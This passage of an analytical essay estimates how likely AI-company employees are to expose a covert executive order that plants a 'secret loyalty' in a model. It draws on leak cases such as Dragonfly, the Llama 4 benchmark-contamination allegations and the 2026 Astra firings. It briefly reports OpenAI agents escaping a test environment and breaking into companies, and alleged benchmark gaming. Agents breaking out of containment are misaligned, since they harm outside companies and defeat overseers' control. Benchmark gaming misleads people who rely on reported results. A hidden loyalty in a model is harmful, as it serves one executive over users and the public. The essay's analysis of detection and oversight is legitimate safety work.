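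In the spring of 2017, Google started work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. The news site The Intercept revealed it on August 1, 2018, using documents and an anonymous source who objected to helping a government oppress its people. According to that report, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff had known about the project. About 1,400 employees soon signed a letter demanding more openness, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

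Dragonfly is the nearest proven case to an executive's secret order, because senior leaders wanted it and kept it from most of their own staff. If 300 people knew for 16 months, one disclosure in 400 person-years gives a rough leak rate of 0.25% per person per year, compared with 0.44% for the FBI hair analysts. At 0.25%, a secret kept by ten people would have about a 5% chance of exposure over two years. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because the estimate rests on a single case, and one that leaked.

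The comparison is also weak because Google needed hundreds of people to build Dragonfly, many of whom had to know what it was for, whereas an executive who wanted a narrow loyalty might need to tell only one or two people.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within about three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within a week of his dismissal.

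This was the fastest and most nearly unanimous employee action in the record, and it supported an executive. The employees knew little about the board's reasons, and a planned sale of employee shares was at risk. If a bystander accused a popular chief executive of corrupting a model, most colleagues might side with the executive, at least until documents came out.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it in July 2023. The whole team could see this, yet the story took about ten months to come out.

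A break-in at OpenAI stayed secret for longer. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April but decided not to tell the public. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, citing two people. If an average of 500 employees knew over those 15 months, this was one disclosure in about 625 person-years, or 0.16% per person per year, close to the Dragonfly figure. The employees may have stayed quiet because they thought the break-in was minor, so the rate for something they considered wrong could be higher.

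### The Llama 4 allegations

The case that most resembles an improper order about post-training is one of the least certain. Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. The next day, someone claiming to work on them posted in a Chinese-language forum that the models had fallen short of their rivals. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster wrote that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training to make the results look acceptable. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable. The poster claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

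Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true" and blamed uneven performance on early problems with the software. VentureBeat reported that readers also doubted the post was authentic. The poster had heard that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of research, had announced her departure the week before, but she praised her managers and promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend.

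Outsiders found a different problem. Nathan Lambert, one of the Tülu 3 researchers, noticed that the Llama 4 score Meta advertised from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, came from a version Meta had not released. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version", so the company had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. An audit of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4.

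Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased model versions to raise its scores.

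LeCun's remark was about the choice of model for each test, which outsiders had already noticed. Although it is often taken as confirming the anonymous post, he didn't say that anyone put test questions into the training data. He had also barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. The central allegation remains unproven because nobody outside Meta has examined the post-training data.

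If the post was genuine, a contributor refused to go along with an improper change to post-training and spoke out within a day of release. That would be encouraging for a company that wants to catch a secret loyalty. But the accuser provided no documents, so the accusation remained unresolved after it was denied. The alleged change would also have benefited Meta as a whole, and much of the team could have known about it.

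### Letters and resignations in 2026

Staff found it easiest to organise around matters that were already public. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

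The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. It asked for technical and political tools to slow automated AI development if necessary, but not for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher count a day later, and Willison recorded 1,324.

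Signing carried little risk for many of these people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as The Decoder noted, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names. An employee accusing the chief executive of wrongdoing would have much more reason to stay anonymous. But the list could also help such an employee find advice, because it names 867 people in the industry who have already taken a public position.

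Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September with a post on X accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), giving up the kind of money that kept many departing OpenAI employees quiet.

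Two Anthropic managers publicly supported parts of Coxon's account while still employed there, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. A 2022 survey had already found similar fears among machine learning researchers, so neither manager was revealing a secret. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not claim it was fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

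Other departures that year were similar. In February several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, published a resignation letter in which he warned that "the world is in peril", according to PC Gamer. In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. These people were willing to accept the consequences of speaking, but they spoke about judgements they had formed over months and did not have to prove that a particular person had done a particular thing.

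The November report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen people familiar with arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their newest internal models were too powerful to release. Some staff wanted to reserve such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

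A secret loyalty would also be harder to expose in a model used only inside the company, because outsiders could not test the model. In the earlier example with two participants and 100 bystanders, ruling out discovery by outsiders lowers the chance of exposure over two years from 27% to about 20%.

### The Astra leak inquiry

The strongest recent evidence that technical secrets leak concerns GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes what followed.

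OpenAI suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three, on October 1 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

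There are conflicting accounts of why they lost their jobs. Balesni said the company had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and Korbak's job included working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach beyond what the researchers had described but doesn't specify it. Outsiders can't judge which account is right, and the public evidence doesn't identify The Information's source.

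It is also unclear how many people knew about Astra's design, but more than a handful knew about the general subject. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki, and staff at several companies had discussed opaque designs that summer. When the secret leaked, a group of colleagues understood it and some of them objected to the direction it represented.

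Wang had access to an executive's email, which she said she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Assistants, administrators and former project members can keep access like this long after people have forgotten about it, so an executive who put a covert order in writing could not be sure who might read it.

### Disclosures by accident

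Companies have also published their own secrets by mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of the unreleased Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search, and Fortune reported its contents. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system.

An accident at xAI went further and exposed models as well as text. In 2025 an employee put an access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private and unreleased models, some of them apparently trained for Musk's other companies. The key still worked about two months after a security firm warned the employee.

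In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link that gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data, including more than 30,000 messages between employees. The link had been online for almost three years.

A covert training file could become public in the same way, even if nobody involved meant to leak it. Paying or threatening employees would not remove this risk, although an executive could reduce it by keeping less on shared systems. Someone would still have to recognise what the file meant. Reporters understood the Mythos draft immediately because they were looking for news of the next model, but a file of travel advice that mentions a teapot museum would interest only people who were already suspicious.

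### Announced policies and hidden acts

AI company staff have organised within days when everyone could see the issue. The November 2023 letter took about three days, and "Pacing the Frontier" came a week after a disclosed incident. Hidden matters took much longer to become public. Dragonfly took 16 months, the OpenAI break-in 15 months, and the threat to departing employees' equity about five years.

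Visibility makes protest easier because employees can check what their colleagues think before taking a risk. A protest over a public contract can begin with a message to a mailing list. An uninvolved employee who suspected that a model had a secret loyalty would have to show evidence to the first colleague he consulted, and that colleague might be a participant.

The hidden cases also involved many people. Hundreds of people knew about Dragonfly and about the break-in, and every departing employee at OpenAI received the exit papers. Perhaps only a few people knew about Anthropic's draft AI bill at first, but the company then circulated it privately. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the draft would have let the federal government halt dangerous training only through one official and one court, while overriding several state laws. The draft leaked, critics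 attacked it, and Anthropic said it would rewrite some of it. The leaker may not have been an employee, since outsiders had copies.

No proven case in the table involves a secret held by fewer than ten people. Either AI companies have had no such secrets worth exposing, which is unlikely, or small secrets have stayed hidden, or people have disclosed them without the public noticing. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Although the record is good evidence of how a large workforce reacts to something it dislikes, we can't learn much from it about how long two or three accomplices could keep an executive's order secret.

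### Do frequent leaks make a grave secret unsafe?

AI companies can't keep their product plans, internal quarrels or model designs out of the press, which gives some reason to think they could hardly hide something as serious as a secret loyalty. A person who will risk their job to leak a product plan should be more willing to do so to expose a betrayal of the public.

But a count of leaks isn't enough to estimate how likely any one secret is to leak. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has 50 leaks a year, so each employee has a 1% chance of leaking something. If each knows 100 confidential things, the average chance that they leak a particular one is 0.01% a year, and ten people would have only a 0.2% chance of exposing it over two years. If people were 50 times as likely to leak that secret because it was so serious, the yearly rate would be 0.5% per person and the two-year chance for the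 group about 10%. The answer depends on how much more likely people are to leak serious secrets, which nobody has measured.

Leakers probably choose safe subjects. More than two dozen people could safely describe internal disputes to Axios because hundreds of others could have said the same. If only ten people know a secret, an investigator starts with ten suspects, possibly including the executive who ordered the investigation. Much of what leaks is also an answer to a reporter's question. Reporters tend to ask about things they have already heard of, such as the next model or a quarrel between managers, so they wouldn't ask about a model's loyalty if nobody suspected it.

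The people who did reveal something hidden often cared about how serious it was. The Dragonfly source acted from conscience, and the alleged Llama 4 insider claimed to have given up a job over something much less serious than a secret loyalty. This suggests a multiplier well above one. But the leak rates for Dragonfly and the break-in were both below the hair analysts' 0.44%, even though hundreds of people knew and a leaker could hide among them. Someone in a group of ten would have a stronger motive to expose a secret loyalty but also a greater fear of being identified. The record gives no sign that the motive usually outweighs the fear, so the frequency of leaks is a weak reason to raise the estimate for a small group.

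The record of AI company employees gives more reason to expect leaks from bystanders than from the people who carried out the change. An evaluator or data engineer who found something odd might not be among the few obvious suspects, and could give a reporter the result without knowing who had ordered the change.

### Has the rate changed?

AI companies have grown quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has several thousand now. If each employee remained as likely to leak, a company with six times the staff would have about six times as many leaks, so more stories in the press don't necessarily mean that employees have become less discreet. Growth would not change the number of participants in a small covert project, though it could add bystanders.

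Information security has tightened over the same period. OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he said was a harmless brainstorming document shared with three outside researchers. In early 2025 Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI let staff on some projects discuss them only with colleagues admitted to the same project. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

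Companies have real reasons to exclude architectures. A stolen design could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and the Free Press Journal reported that police recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. But the exclusion would matter little to an evaluator looking for a secret loyalty, who would mostly need the training records.

Dismissals have not stopped staff talking about internal disputes. Axios found its two dozen sources less than eight weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. But the dismissals may have discouraged more specific disclosures to the people best able to investigate. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that all three feared a chilling effect on the company's culture. OpenAI says it encourages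 internal criticism and is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Both accounts could be true if staff feel free to argue inside the company but are nervous about talking to outsiders.

Nobody publishes the number of secrets, leaks and leak inquiries at these companies, so the change in each person's leak rate is unknown. For a secret loyalty, who controls the inquiries probably matters more than how many there are. If a chief executive can order security staff to examine employees' phones after a damaging story, he can use a legitimate search for a leaker to find the person who exposed him. A company could reduce this danger by requiring an independent board member to approve any leak inquiry that concerns an allegation against a senior executive.
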